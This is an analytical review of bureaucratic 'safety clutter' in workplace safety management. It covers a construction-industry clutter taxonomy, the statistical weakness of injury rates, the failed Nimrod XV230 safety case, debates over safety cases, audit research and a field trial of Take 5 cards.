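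A company has to recognize clutter before it can remove it without weakening protection. In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues developed a way to classify clutter in the North American construction industry. They held three day-long focus groups with 29 experienced professionals. A researcher then followed 26 supervisors, foremen and other field staff through full shifts at 11 building and utility sites, for about 200 hours. Because workers in a pilot had found it hard to describe clutter in the abstract, the researcher asked the staff about whatever they were doing at the time, including its purpose and how long it took.

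Their definition differs from the 2018 one because they treat clutter as waste within a safety activity. A form can therefore be useful even if one of its fields, approval steps or deadlines is clutter. Conditional clutter is waste that better design, timing, targeting or access could remove. Pure clutter is wasteful however well people carry it out, because the idea behind it is wrong or out of date. The researchers identified eleven types of clutter, grouped into three families of conditional clutter and one of pure clutter.

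| Form and family | Type | How to recognize it | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: excessive | Overcomplicated | Jargon, confusing order or many branching steps | An online hazard analysis that takes 45 minutes |
| Conditional: excessive | Overdone | More detail, steps or output than does any good | A permit with four signatures, only one from a department with relevant oversight |
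| Conditional: excessive | Repetitive | A second round that adds nothing to the first | Three meetings between 6:25 and the start of work at 9:25 |
| Conditional: irrelevant | Misguided | The wrong people lead it or receive it | A welder's training on issues unrelated to welding |
| Conditional: irrelevant | Misplaced | The wrong time or place | A pre-job meeting in a trailer, long before work begins |
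| Conditional: irrelevant | Dead-end | Nobody reads or uses the result | A dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read |
| Conditional: inaccessible | Unreachable | A technical or practical barrier blocks access | A reporting system that fails when the site's internet is weak |
| Conditional: inaccessible | Noisy | Minor items crowd out critical ones | A pre-job form with dozens of low-value checkboxes |
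| Conditional: inaccessible | Buried | The item exists, but nothing points to it | Lessons from past incidents in PDFs without bookmarks |
| Pure: invalid | Incorrect | It rests on an assumption that evidence has disproved | Using the recorded injury rate to judge the risk of deaths |
| Pure: invalid | Obsolete | It has outlived the work it was for | New-starter training on tasks no longer in the job |

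The two forms call for different responses. The trailer meeting may become useful if the supervisor holds it where the crew will work, a few minutes before the work starts. Shortening the obsolete training would still leave people learning about tasks they never do. One activity can also contain several types of clutter. A near-miss system might require the same details twice, mix serious reports in with many trivial ones and send them all to a manager who has no time to read them. It could still be worth repairing.

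The classification is based on what practitioners consider wasteful. Raheemy and colleagues define clutter as effort that does not improve the safety of work, but they did not measure whether any of these features improved it. One electrician told them he did not believe any of his paperwork helped people be safe. He would have known how long the paperwork took, but could not easily have seen whether it had prevented an accident. The researchers did look for counterexamples, including steps that seemed repetitive but supported a useful discussion or decision, and adjusted their definitions to allow for them.

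The researchers also chose sites and participants for variety, so the study does not estimate how common each type is. One person with a background in construction safety did all the site observation. Some examples could fit more than one type. The overlap with the Australian findings is encouraging, but Lingard worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

Healthcare staff in Britain and Australia made similar complaints in a survey by Halligan and colleagues. According to the summary in PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023), they often named paperwork and duplication. They also named intentional rounding, in which nurses check on patients at set intervals. A nurse may reasonably feel that fixed rounds waste effort on patients who are asleep and well, but on the same round they may find a patient who has fallen and can't reach the call button.

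## How paperwork displaces attention to risk

A useless form wastes time and money, but it makes work more dangerous only if it displaces something that was keeping people safe. It could take up time that a supervisor would have spent on site, or teach workers to do safety checks without thinking. The general language of safety management could sideline the people who know the local hazards, and managers could take a low injury rate as a sign that a dangerous operation is safe. Researchers have documented each of these effects in some workplaces, but it is mostly an inference that the effects lead to injuries. Even Raheemy and colleagues, who think clutter makes deaths harder to prevent, acknowledge that the evidence does not yet establish a direct causal link.

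### Time away from the job

One worker in their study of North American construction sites had to complete four documents every morning: a hazard assessment, a sheet on dropped objects, a fall protection plan and a harness sheet. This took more than an hour and a half. The documents covered real dangers, since falls and falling tools kill construction workers. But a field leader complained of wasted time that "does not let me be onsite", and another participant had to attend a meeting at three o'clock, when the crew was working in the heat and most needed a visit.

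These are estimates by people who resented the time, not averages for the industry.

More time on site could prevent some serious accidents. Raheemy and colleagues cite research that traces most serious injuries and deaths in construction to two conditions: the crew has no work plan or doesn't follow it, or the direct controls on a hazard are missing or inadequate. A supervisor walking the site could notice a missing guardrail, so the research supports the complaint about long forms. It also supports some paperwork, because crews need a work plan to follow. And some supervisors would use the time saved on forms to keep the job on schedule rather than to look for hazards.

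### Tasks that workers consider pointless

In *Untangling Safety Management* (2024), Størkersen and Fyhn draw on two decades of their research in construction, aquaculture, fisheries and education, including interviews with more than a hundred people. A clear majority were frustrated by management systems, software and reporting procedures that took time from what they called their real job. The anthropologist David Graeber wrote about "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them consider worthless. Størkersen and Fyhn found no such jobs, but almost everyone they interviewed had some of what they call "bullshit tasks", such as writing long records of simple routine chores or entering reports into systems that they never saw anyone use.

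Paperwork can damage the work it is supposed to support. A group of energy consultants had to fill in new digital forms meant to ensure they followed regulations and standards. The forms took up so much of each consultation that customers ended up with unsatisfactory solutions, and some consultants bypassed the system by making an informal deal.

On "paper-free" building sites, builders were supposed to work from a digital model so that nobody would build from an outdated printout. At every such site the researchers visited, builders used paper drawings anyway, sometimes in secret. The model was never perfect, so they had to make changes as they built, and the software gave them no way to record these changes. Builders could therefore still end up working from conflicting drawings, and managers were less likely to notice the conflicts when the drawings were hidden.

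Størkersen and Fyhn say that the chapter does not rest on a straightforward research design, and that they also saw many benefits of safety and quality management. They did not count accidents. They point out that some reports are extremely useful to the people who receive them, but the sender never learns this because the report disappears into a computer system. The interviews still show that operational staff, managers and regulators all spend time on tasks whose purpose they can't see.

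### Surface compliance and cynicism

People who think a task is pointless have little reason to do it well. Surface compliance means completing a required safety task without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt. One foreman told Raheemy and colleagues that many of his activities were a "check in the box process".

Badly designed software can encourage workers to enter inaccurate records. Størkersen and Fyhn describe menus that stop the work until the user ticks the right box, even when none of the options fits the situation. A worker with a crane waiting might well choose whichever option lets the job continue. The record would then be wrong, but a manager reading it could not tell it from an accurate one and might be falsely assured.

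Repetition can have a similar effect. A supervisor described a crew that had three meetings on the same day, for the same task, about the danger of heat and how to deal with it. By the third meeting the crew has little reason to listen, and may miss a change since the morning, such as a broken water cooler.

Workers may also become cynical about safety in general. One participant said that after any accident, management wants everyone to retake training they have already had, and that this does not help. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a survey of 16,000 workers in several industries that found widespread cynicism about the goal of zero accidents. The survey is good evidence that the cynicism exists, but it doesn't show that paperwork causes it or that cynical workers have more accidents.

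### How general rules push out local knowledge

Experienced workers know things about their equipment and surroundings that a general safety system leaves out. *When safety science meets the practitioners* (Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen, 2014) argues that such a system can push this knowledge aside. The paper draws on the sociologist Stein Bråten's idea of a "model monopoly". When a discussion uses only one side's concepts, people on the other side may know a great deal about the problem but be unable to get that knowledge taken into account. For example, a train driver might know that low sun makes a certain signal hard to see, but not how to express this in a risk analysis.

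The first case is the Norwegian railways. The state railway had long managed safety through detailed rules about signals, trains and tracks, which it had developed from experience and accidents. The head of its safety office reported directly to the managing director. In 1993, after a change in the law, the company appointed a director of health, safety and environment and moved the head of the safety office two levels down, under the new director.

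The government set up a separate railway regulator in 1996. It initially hired only two people with a background in railway safety, and its first two managing directors came from safety work in the oil industry. The regulator mainly audited management systems. In one audit, it concluded that the National Rail Administration, the new body in charge of the tracks, had no visible management system.

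Meanwhile, the head of the traffic safety office was worried about the Røros line because it lacked automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver fails to brake at a red signal. He warned senior managers in two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997, but they did not react. On 4 January 2000, two trains collided on the line at Åsta, and 19 people died. The managing director of the state railway told the inquiry that he could not remember receiving the 1996 memo and had believed the line was safe.

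Almklov and colleagues consider it conceivable that the head of safety would have had more success if he had kept his old rank. But managers might have ignored a higher-ranking official too. The public inquiry drew almost the opposite lesson. It blamed the Rail Administration for too little safety management, because the agency had neither analysed nor followed up known deficiencies. Both explanations fit the facts, because either a formal risk analysis or a specialist with direct access to senior managers might have brought the missing equipment to their attention.

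After the accident, the Rail Administration analysed the risks on every section of track. In several cases the analyses changed decisions, such as the layout of new stations. But specialists in fields such as maintenance found the new system too abstract for daily work and tended to rely on their own expertise. A project group tried to rewrite the traffic rules starting from a risk analysis, but did not trust this method to make the rules safe enough. It went back to the existing rules and its knowledge of railways, and used risk analysis to look for dangers in the revised rules. This suggests that general methods worked better as a check on local knowledge than as a replacement for it.

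The second case, Norwegian coastal shipping, draws on two projects that included interviews with about 80 seafarers and some 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. An international code requires ships to have a safety management system, and many small family firms hired consultants because they did not know how to build one. The captain of a passenger vessel recalled that he and his consultant had tried to keep their system as small and clear as possible, at about 43 pages. By the time of the interview, he could no longer say how long it was. An employee of an industry association complained that the same rules applied to oil tankers and to small boats carrying sand along the coast.

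The five firms that Norway had authorized to certify these systems also developed them as consultants. Almklov and colleagues do not question the consultants' good intentions but note that a consultant may want a follow-up contract or may save work by selling every client a similar system.

In both cases, practical knowledge mainly lost status. Crews still needed it to run trains and ships safely, but it had less influence on decisions. Almklov and colleagues did not study the overall effect on safety.

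*Traps and tricks of safety management at sea* compares Norwegian seafarers with coastal fishers, who came under safety management regulation almost twenty years later. It found that the fishers had practical skills and focused on operations, while the seafarers had to deal with ill-fitting procedures and extensive documentation. But accidents are frequent in both industries, so the fishers' later start with formal safety management evidently did not make fishing safe.

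Companies can try to get local knowledge into procedures by having workers help write them. *Safety a collective and embedded competency* (2024), an ethnographic study, recommends this but concludes that it works only if leaders are responsive.

### When the injury rate replaces the goal

Many companies judge their safety by the total recordable injury rate, or TRIR. In the United States, a recordable injury is broadly one that causes death, time off work, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. The rate is the number of such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

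TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A company with 4 injuries in 400,000 hours therefore has a rate of 2.0. This is a poor estimate of the underlying risk, because four is a small number and whether a falling hammer hits a shoulder or the floor is largely luck. If injuries happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The 95% interval for the underlying rate then runs from about 0.5 to 5.1, so the company could be much safer than its rate suggests, or more than twice as dangerous.

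Suppose the company's true rate is 2.0 and never changes. In about 24% of years it will have two injuries or fewer and report a rate of 1.0 or less. In about 21% of years it will have at least six and report 3.0 or more. A manager could earn a bonus one year and lose it the next even though the work had not changed. Larger companies have less of this problem. A company with 40 injuries in 4 million hours also has a rate of 2.0, but its interval is about 1.4 to 2.7.

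*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), by Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, analysed 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work. It found that 96 to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with fatalities. A client who chooses the contractor with the lower rate may therefore be rewarding luck, and has little reason to expect fewer deaths. The random share shrinks as a company accumulates more hours. But even a precise rate could be a poor guide to the risk of death, because the sprains and cuts that make up much of it often have different causes from fatal accidents.

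A misleading measure can increase risk if people try to improve the number instead of the work. Dekker described "numbers games" in 2014, and Dekker and Pitzer cite a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The review found little research on how safety incentives affect reporting, but experts and industry officials suggested that rewards for low injury rates and drug tests after an incident may discourage workers from reporting injuries. If a worker slips on an oily step and nobody reports it, the step will probably stay oily. It is plausible that incentives increase risk in this way, but the review's evidence was largely expert opinion.

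A low injury rate can also reassure managers about hazards it does not measure. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out, and the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. According to Dekker and Pitzer, this followed six years of supposedly incident-free and injury-free performance.

Hours before the explosion, the crew reduced the pressure inside the well to test whether it was sealed. The readings showed that it was not, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for them. Senior managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the managers missed two chances to prevent the disaster, because they did not look further into the test or ask whether more fluid was flowing out of the well than into it. Dekker and Pitzer regard his argument as hindsight.

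The visitors could not have seen the danger in the injury rate, because it counts people who have already been hurt, and a leaking well hurts nobody until it blows out. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that despite the deaths it had achieved an "exemplary statistical safety record", measured partly by its TRIR. The case shows that a company can have good injury figures while a control on a major hazard is failing. It does not show that the figures caused the failure, since a crew can misread a pressure test whatever its company measures.

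### Does bureaucracy explain stalled progress?

In a literature review, Dekker and Pitzer conclude that practices based on compliance, control and quantification "could be partly responsible" for these surprises and for the fact that injury rates in many industries have stopped falling. They suggest that numbers and targets give senior managers an illusion of control, and that companies put resources into unproductive work, such as investigating every incident. They also suggest that outdated practices stop people from adapting to real conditions, and that the pressure to look good suppresses bad news.

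Dekker and Pitzer explain the surprises more convincingly than the plateau, because a manager who hears no bad news and trusts the injury rate can easily overlook a major hazard. To explain the plateau, they would need to show that injuries would have kept falling if companies had managed safety differently. Their review did not test this, and they chose the parts of the literature that dealt with the practices they suspected.

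A plateau in injury rates is weak evidence by itself because steady progress can look like one. If an industry halves its injury rate every ten years, the rate might fall from 8 injuries per 200,000 hours to 4, then to 2, 1 and 0.5. The first decade removes four injuries and the fourth removes only half an injury, so the graph flattens even though the industry is improving at the same pace. Progress may also slow because companies fix the easiest problems first. Or the work may have become more hazardous while safety management kept the injury rate from rising. In many countries, injury rates fell for decades while safety bureaucracy was growing, so the bureaucracy can't explain the plateau unless its effects changed.

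Dekker and Pitzer's argument about reporting also complicates the claim that progress has stopped. If companies are hiding more and more injuries, the recorded rate should keep falling, not level off. And if the rate is too unreliable to show that a company is safe, it is also doubtful evidence that progress has stopped. Deaths are harder to hide, and Raheemy and colleagues report that deaths and serious injuries in North American construction have levelled off too. This is better evidence of a plateau, but the cause remains just as uncertain.

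Comparing similar companies whose paperwork had grown at different speeds would be a better test, if researchers counted serious harm instead of relying on the injury rate. The results might differ between industries. Dekker and Pitzer accept that how much a practice contributes depends on how safe the industry already is and on the kind of accident the practice is meant to prevent. Written procedures that add little at an airline could still save lives at a company that has never assessed its hazards.

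## The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who produced the Nimrod's safety case had the relevant hazard on their list. They worked on the document from 2001 to 2005 and accepted it. BP's managers, by contrast, couldn't have learned about the hazard at the Macondo well from the injury rate, because it didn't measure that hazard.

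Most of the public evidence about the safety case comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the defence secretary appointed in 2007 to examine the wider causes of the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticizes organizations and named individuals. Hugh Pennington, in his London Review of Books review, *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked on ministry premises with some ministry staff, but has no doubt about his independence. Even so, Haddon-Cave's statements about people's motives are one investigator's judgement rather than a court's findings.

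### Fuel beside a hot duct

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in 1969. A duct carrying hot air from the engines ran through a compartment next to one of its fuel tanks, and the same compartment contained fuel couplings, the joints between pipes. In a speech at the oil industry's Piper 25 conference in 2013, Haddon-Cave said the hot pipes were at 400 degrees.

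According to the review's executive summary, three design changes played a crucial part. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 to supply an extra cooling unit, and made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling. He could not be certain of the source, because enemy forces nearby had cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the crew could not have controlled the fire, because it broke out in a place they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

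### The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence unit that managed the fleet, was the customer. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, did the first two phases, and the project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

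Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In his account, this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. An engineer who already believes an aircraft is safe will see an unresolved fire hazard as an unfinished entry on a form rather than an urgent problem.

The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The refuelling equipment had been permanent for only about 15 years when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. Even a record with no fatal fires does not rule out a serious risk. For example, a hypothetical fleet that has made 30,000 flights without a fatal fire could still, at 95% confidence, have a risk as high as 1 in 10,000 per flight.

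### What failed at each handover

The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, and did not make sure that the people who operated the Nimrod were sufficiently involved. It would have been better to start by taking some of them and an engineer through an actual aircraft, compartment by compartment, and asking how the equipment in each could affect the equipment beside it, which engineers call a zonal hazard analysis. The AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft that has been in service for some time, or has been modified, will probably need one for the whole aircraft. The Nimrod met both conditions. The project team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", as Army Technology reported.

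BAE Systems planned its two phases poorly and rushed them. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. The company could have caught this with a rule against calling the analysis finished while a potentially catastrophic hazard has no rating.

BAE Systems then presented the work to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the misleading impression that the task was complete and ready to be signed off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Many of these hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting. Anyone there could have asked for a list of the catastrophic hazards still open without knowing anything about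 fuel systems. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and apologized unreservedly.

An honest answer at the meeting would have helped, but the customer and the adviser could also have found the open hazards in the reports. The project team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them, so its signature looked like independent confirmation but gave no information about the aircraft. Even a quick random check would probably have found an open hazard. If 40% of the entries are open, five picked at random will include at least one open hazard about 92% of the time, and ten will more than 99% of the time. A conscientious adviser would have started with the most severe hazards and compared the evidence for each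 with the aircraft itself.

In the third phase, the project team rated the outstanding risks and classed H73, an unresolved fire hazard, as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. The rating made the hazard acceptable on paper, but the duct and the fuel couplings stayed where they were. Someone outside the team should have had to approve any such rating for a catastrophic hazard, and should have asked what evidence supported it.

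The team also had a warning in November 2004, when the duct to the cooling unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". If there had been a rule to reopen all hazards connected with a component whenever it failed, somebody would have gone back to H73.

The false assurance grew as the document passed from one organization to the next. BAE Systems' presentation made the analysis look complete, QinetiQ's signature made it look checked, and the project team's rating made the worst hazard look acceptable. A senior officer who saw only the finished case would have had three reasons for confidence even if no one had made the aircraft safer.

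### The pressures on the project team

These failures happened in a ministry that was cutting costs and reorganizing itself. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how the ministry's logistics organization set out to reduce its output costs by 20% in five years. The project team had to save money while supporting operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, and to keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late.

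In 1998, a review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force. These concerns were dismissed as "crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting about the team's report. Over the following years, the ministry abolished some of its own safeguards, including the post of Chief Engineer, full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of airworthiness supervision above him.

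Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganizations contributed significantly to the project team's failures but did not excuse them. These changes also make Nimrod a less clear example of too much bureaucracy, because the team had a large document that did little good but had also lost formal checks that might have revealed how bad the document was.

### Shorter cases about risk

Haddon-Cave called the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", but he did not recommend abolishing it. He wanted the ministry to write the cases in-house, make them more focused, proportionate and relevant, and rename them "Risk Cases". In his 2017 speech, he said a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

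A short safety case that opened with the unresolved catastrophic hazards would have been harder to sign without noticing them. Brevity alone would not have saved XV230, though, because a short case could have left out H73 altogether. Writing the case in-house would help in another way, because people who have to operate an aircraft learn more from analysing it than from receiving a contractor's report. But they may share the belief that it is safe, and Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four general principles, so an in-house case would still need an outside critic.

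The ministry accepted most of his recommendations, and Haddon-Cave praised the speed and thoroughness of its response. The military regulator's manual on safety cases for aircraft, the MASSC, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the same shortcomings. Regulators evidently remember the lesson, but this guidance doesn't show that safety cases have improved.

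### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of engineered systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that the method invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear evidence the same way. Engineers who have to argue that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so.

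According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), her alternative is for developers to try to show how a system can become unsafe. For the Nimrod, this would have meant asking how fuel could reach the hot duct. Thirty years of safe flying is some evidence that the aircraft is safe, but it doesn't show how fuel could reach the duct.

Leveson's objection extends to the people who check safety cases. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae explained her view that regulators who receive an argument for safety adopt the mindset of the people presenting it, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from the same bias. A later message said that any method can produce a bad argument, so the objection matters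 only if safety cases lead people to wrong conclusions more often than prescribed measures would. Another message reported no difference in how assessors worked under the two regimes, since companies sometimes presented the same case for the same equipment in both.

That last piece of experience is useful, but it can't settle the matter, because an assessor who shares a company's bias won't recognize it. Accident statistics are unlikely to settle it either. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that industries mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there is too little data to measure how well safety cases work.

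### The replies of proponents

Defenders of safety cases concede several points to critics. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write the case only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost. That is fair, but it does not make safety cases more effective. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that the problems Leveson identifies are similar to those Haddon-Cave found.

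Their main answer is to require a written case against safety as well. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, requires a systematic, documented search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold. It also proposes a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose the Nimrod safety case had claimed that a fire near the duct was very unlikely because none had ever destroyed an aircraft. The fuel couplings beside the duct would have been a rebutting defeater, and the relatively recent refuelling equipment would have been an undercutting one, because it made the older part of the flying record less relevant.

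Independent review can also help. *Assurance 2.0* regards competent, diligent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. By then the safety case's authors have a conclusion to defend and a customer waiting for it. Reviewers also need the time and the duty to look for faults, since QinetiQ was nominally independent and still did not read the reports.

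Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. A percentage could easily become another source of false assurance. A plain statement of what a safety case's writers don't know is more useful, because readers can act on it.

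These measures would improve many safety cases, but the Nimrod case shows how they could fail. BAE Systems had already recorded the crucial doubt, as hazard H73. A company could list defeaters as mechanically as it lists hazards, choosing ones that are easy to answer. Recording an objection protects people only if someone must resolve it before the aircraft flies and has the authority to ground the aircraft until then.

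Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries. They suggest that healthcare might do best to use safety cases to set out risks rather than to show a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This would remove some of the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, but somebody would still have to decide whether the aircraft, or the hospital's new software, is safe enough to use.

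### Was the document to blame?

*Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, gives the account most critical of safety cases, saying that Haddon-Cave cited their use as a major contributor to the accident. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, makes the narrower criticism that the Nimrod safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition apart.

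Haddon-Cave's summary better supports the narrower criticism. The design flaws had lain dormant for years before anyone started the safety case, so the document did not create the danger. He also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. This judgement is counterfactual but plausible, because Nimrod engineers could open a panel and look at the duct, whereas the planners behind Clarke's fantasy documents had little experience of the disasters they were planning for.

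The accident is therefore strong evidence against documents that people write and sign without investigating, but weak evidence against safety cases as such. This defence has limits, because defenders of any method can say it would have worked if people had done it properly. Most people believe that an aircraft that has flown for 30 years is safe, so a regime that fails whenever busy people believe this will fail often.

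## What trials and field studies of safety routines have found

The Nimrod case shows how badly a safety routine can fail, but one accident can't show how often routines fail or whether people would be safer without them. Researchers have studied these questions by analysing audit reports, watching construction crews and, in a few companies, removing safety rules. They have fairly good evidence that some common routines hardly influence the work, but much weaker evidence that removing a routine raises or lowers the number of injuries. In the strongest experiment, government inspections reduced injuries.

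### What auditors look at

In *The Audit Explosion* (1994), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to fields such as medicine and teaching. Auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they mostly check its internal systems of control. The organization then makes its work easier to audit, usually by keeping more records. Power argued that audits can reassure people without giving them much information, and that when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing.

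In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe raised similar doubts about safety audits in Australia. They criticized paperwork for its own sake, auditors who lacked independence or competence, and scoring. A site manager whose bonus depends on the audit score, for example, has a reason to argue about the score instead of discussing the hazard. Their criticisms don't establish how often audits go wrong in these ways.

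For *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions from audits and concluded that audits provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems. In an episode of The Safety of Work about the research, Hutchinson said that some audits were "very poorly calibrated to actually exploring and eliciting work". The episode also covered the weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements.

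Corrective actions are an imperfect measure of an audit's value. Adding a signature and writing a missing rescue plan are both corrections to paperwork, but only the rescue plan is likely to save anyone. A supervisor may also repair a broken guard during the audit, so the repair is never recorded as a corrective action. Corrective actions also don't measure whether injuries fell afterwards.

Researchers outside Dekker and Rae's group have found a similar mismatch. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a Norwegian case study, Bjelle and Sydnes concluded that companies managed safety largely through operational experience and wrote little down, while auditors concentrated on formal documents and on evidence from higher levels of the organization. This supports the claim that auditors can miss the work that keeps people safe, but it doesn't show that the companies' informal methods were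 good enough.

### Audits before major accidents

In a companion study, *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't, and identified nine kinds of audit failure in four groups.

Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. Others knew about a problem but did not deal with it adequately as it got worse. In some cases, people were confused about the audit's purpose or scope. These cases include audits that focused on paperwork over operations, and audits that missed a threat while praising the company's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently". A silent failure creates false assurance because a manager worried about a corroded pipe may stop worrying after reading the praise.

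The 44 reports can't show how often audits fail, because an audit that prevents an accident doesn't appear in an accident report. They also can't show that a focus on paperwork causes accidents. If nine out of ten companies had audits that focused on paperwork, about nine out of ten companies with major accidents would have them too, even if the audits made no difference. The investigators also knew which hazard had led to the accident, while the auditors had to pick it out from many others. The study is more useful as a list of faults to look for in an audit.

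### Switching the Take 5 on and off

Researchers can test the Take 5 more directly, because a site can start and stop using it. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested it this way at an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers, 30 to 40 of whom were on site each day. Each card had 11 boxes to tick and a table for listing hazards and controls.

The researchers observed the site for three months before changing anything. Managers then told the crews to use the cards intensively for two weeks, made the cards optional, banned them, and finally made them optional again. In the intensive phase, the workers agreed to fill in at least three cards a day, and managers kept reminding them. The crews had filled in about 100 cards a month before these changes. They filled in 101 a day in the intensive phase and about 9 to 11 a day in the optional phases. Managers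 reported no card use during the ban, although the researcher on site came across two cases.

The researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card. Workers did change their plans at other times, such as when they went back to the workshop for a different tool after seeing the site. Many filled in their cards before they arrived. One had completed a whole booklet in advance, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Others filled them in after the job, and sometimes one person did them for the whole group. One worker asked the researcher whether he wanted "to see me do one blind". Workers often listed controls they did not use and left out controls they did.

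The study also counted signs of "heedfulness", such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague, and found no differences between the phases. This is limited evidence that heedfulness did not change. The published results group the counts for each behaviour into bands, and the top band is more than 50 sightings, so a rise from 60 to 150 would not show up. Some of the behaviours, such as eating ice cream or calling a colleague "bro", have little to do with hazards. Only two, discussing the weather and waiting for other workers to finish, concern the surroundings. A worker who had become better at noticing an unprotected edge could therefore have scored the same as before.

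The lack of changed plans is more convincing, but it can't rule out an occasional benefit. Suppose the researchers had watched workers fill in 100 cards and seen no change of plan. At 95% confidence, as many as 3% of cards could still lead to a change. On the strictest reading of the site's policy, workers should have completed more than 2,000 cards a month, so 3% would mean about 60 better plans a month. At five minutes per card, filling in 2,000 cards would take about 167 hours, which could well be worthwhile for that many better plans. However, a card written in a canteen the day before is unlikely to improve a plan even 3% of the time.

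Some workers and supervisors said Take 5 cards could be useful, but always for someone else or for another job. The researchers call this the "Not for Me" effect. Experienced workers thought the cards might help novices, although they had not learned that way themselves. Workers also suggested the cards for jobs at height or in confined spaces, but those doing such jobs did not find them helpful. The researchers could not properly test whether the cards teach novices anything, because the trial was short and the site had few novices.

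The cards did offer protection from blame. During the ban, one crew still filled them in before a risky job they had never done, explaining that they wanted to "cover their ass". On another day, after heavy pipes fell off a crane while the same crew was working, managers told the workers to fill in a card. Workers also told the researchers that people commonly write or update a card after an accident, and sometimes alter the site to match it. The paper suggests that companies stop using the Take 5, but more strongly urges investigators to stop examining the cards.

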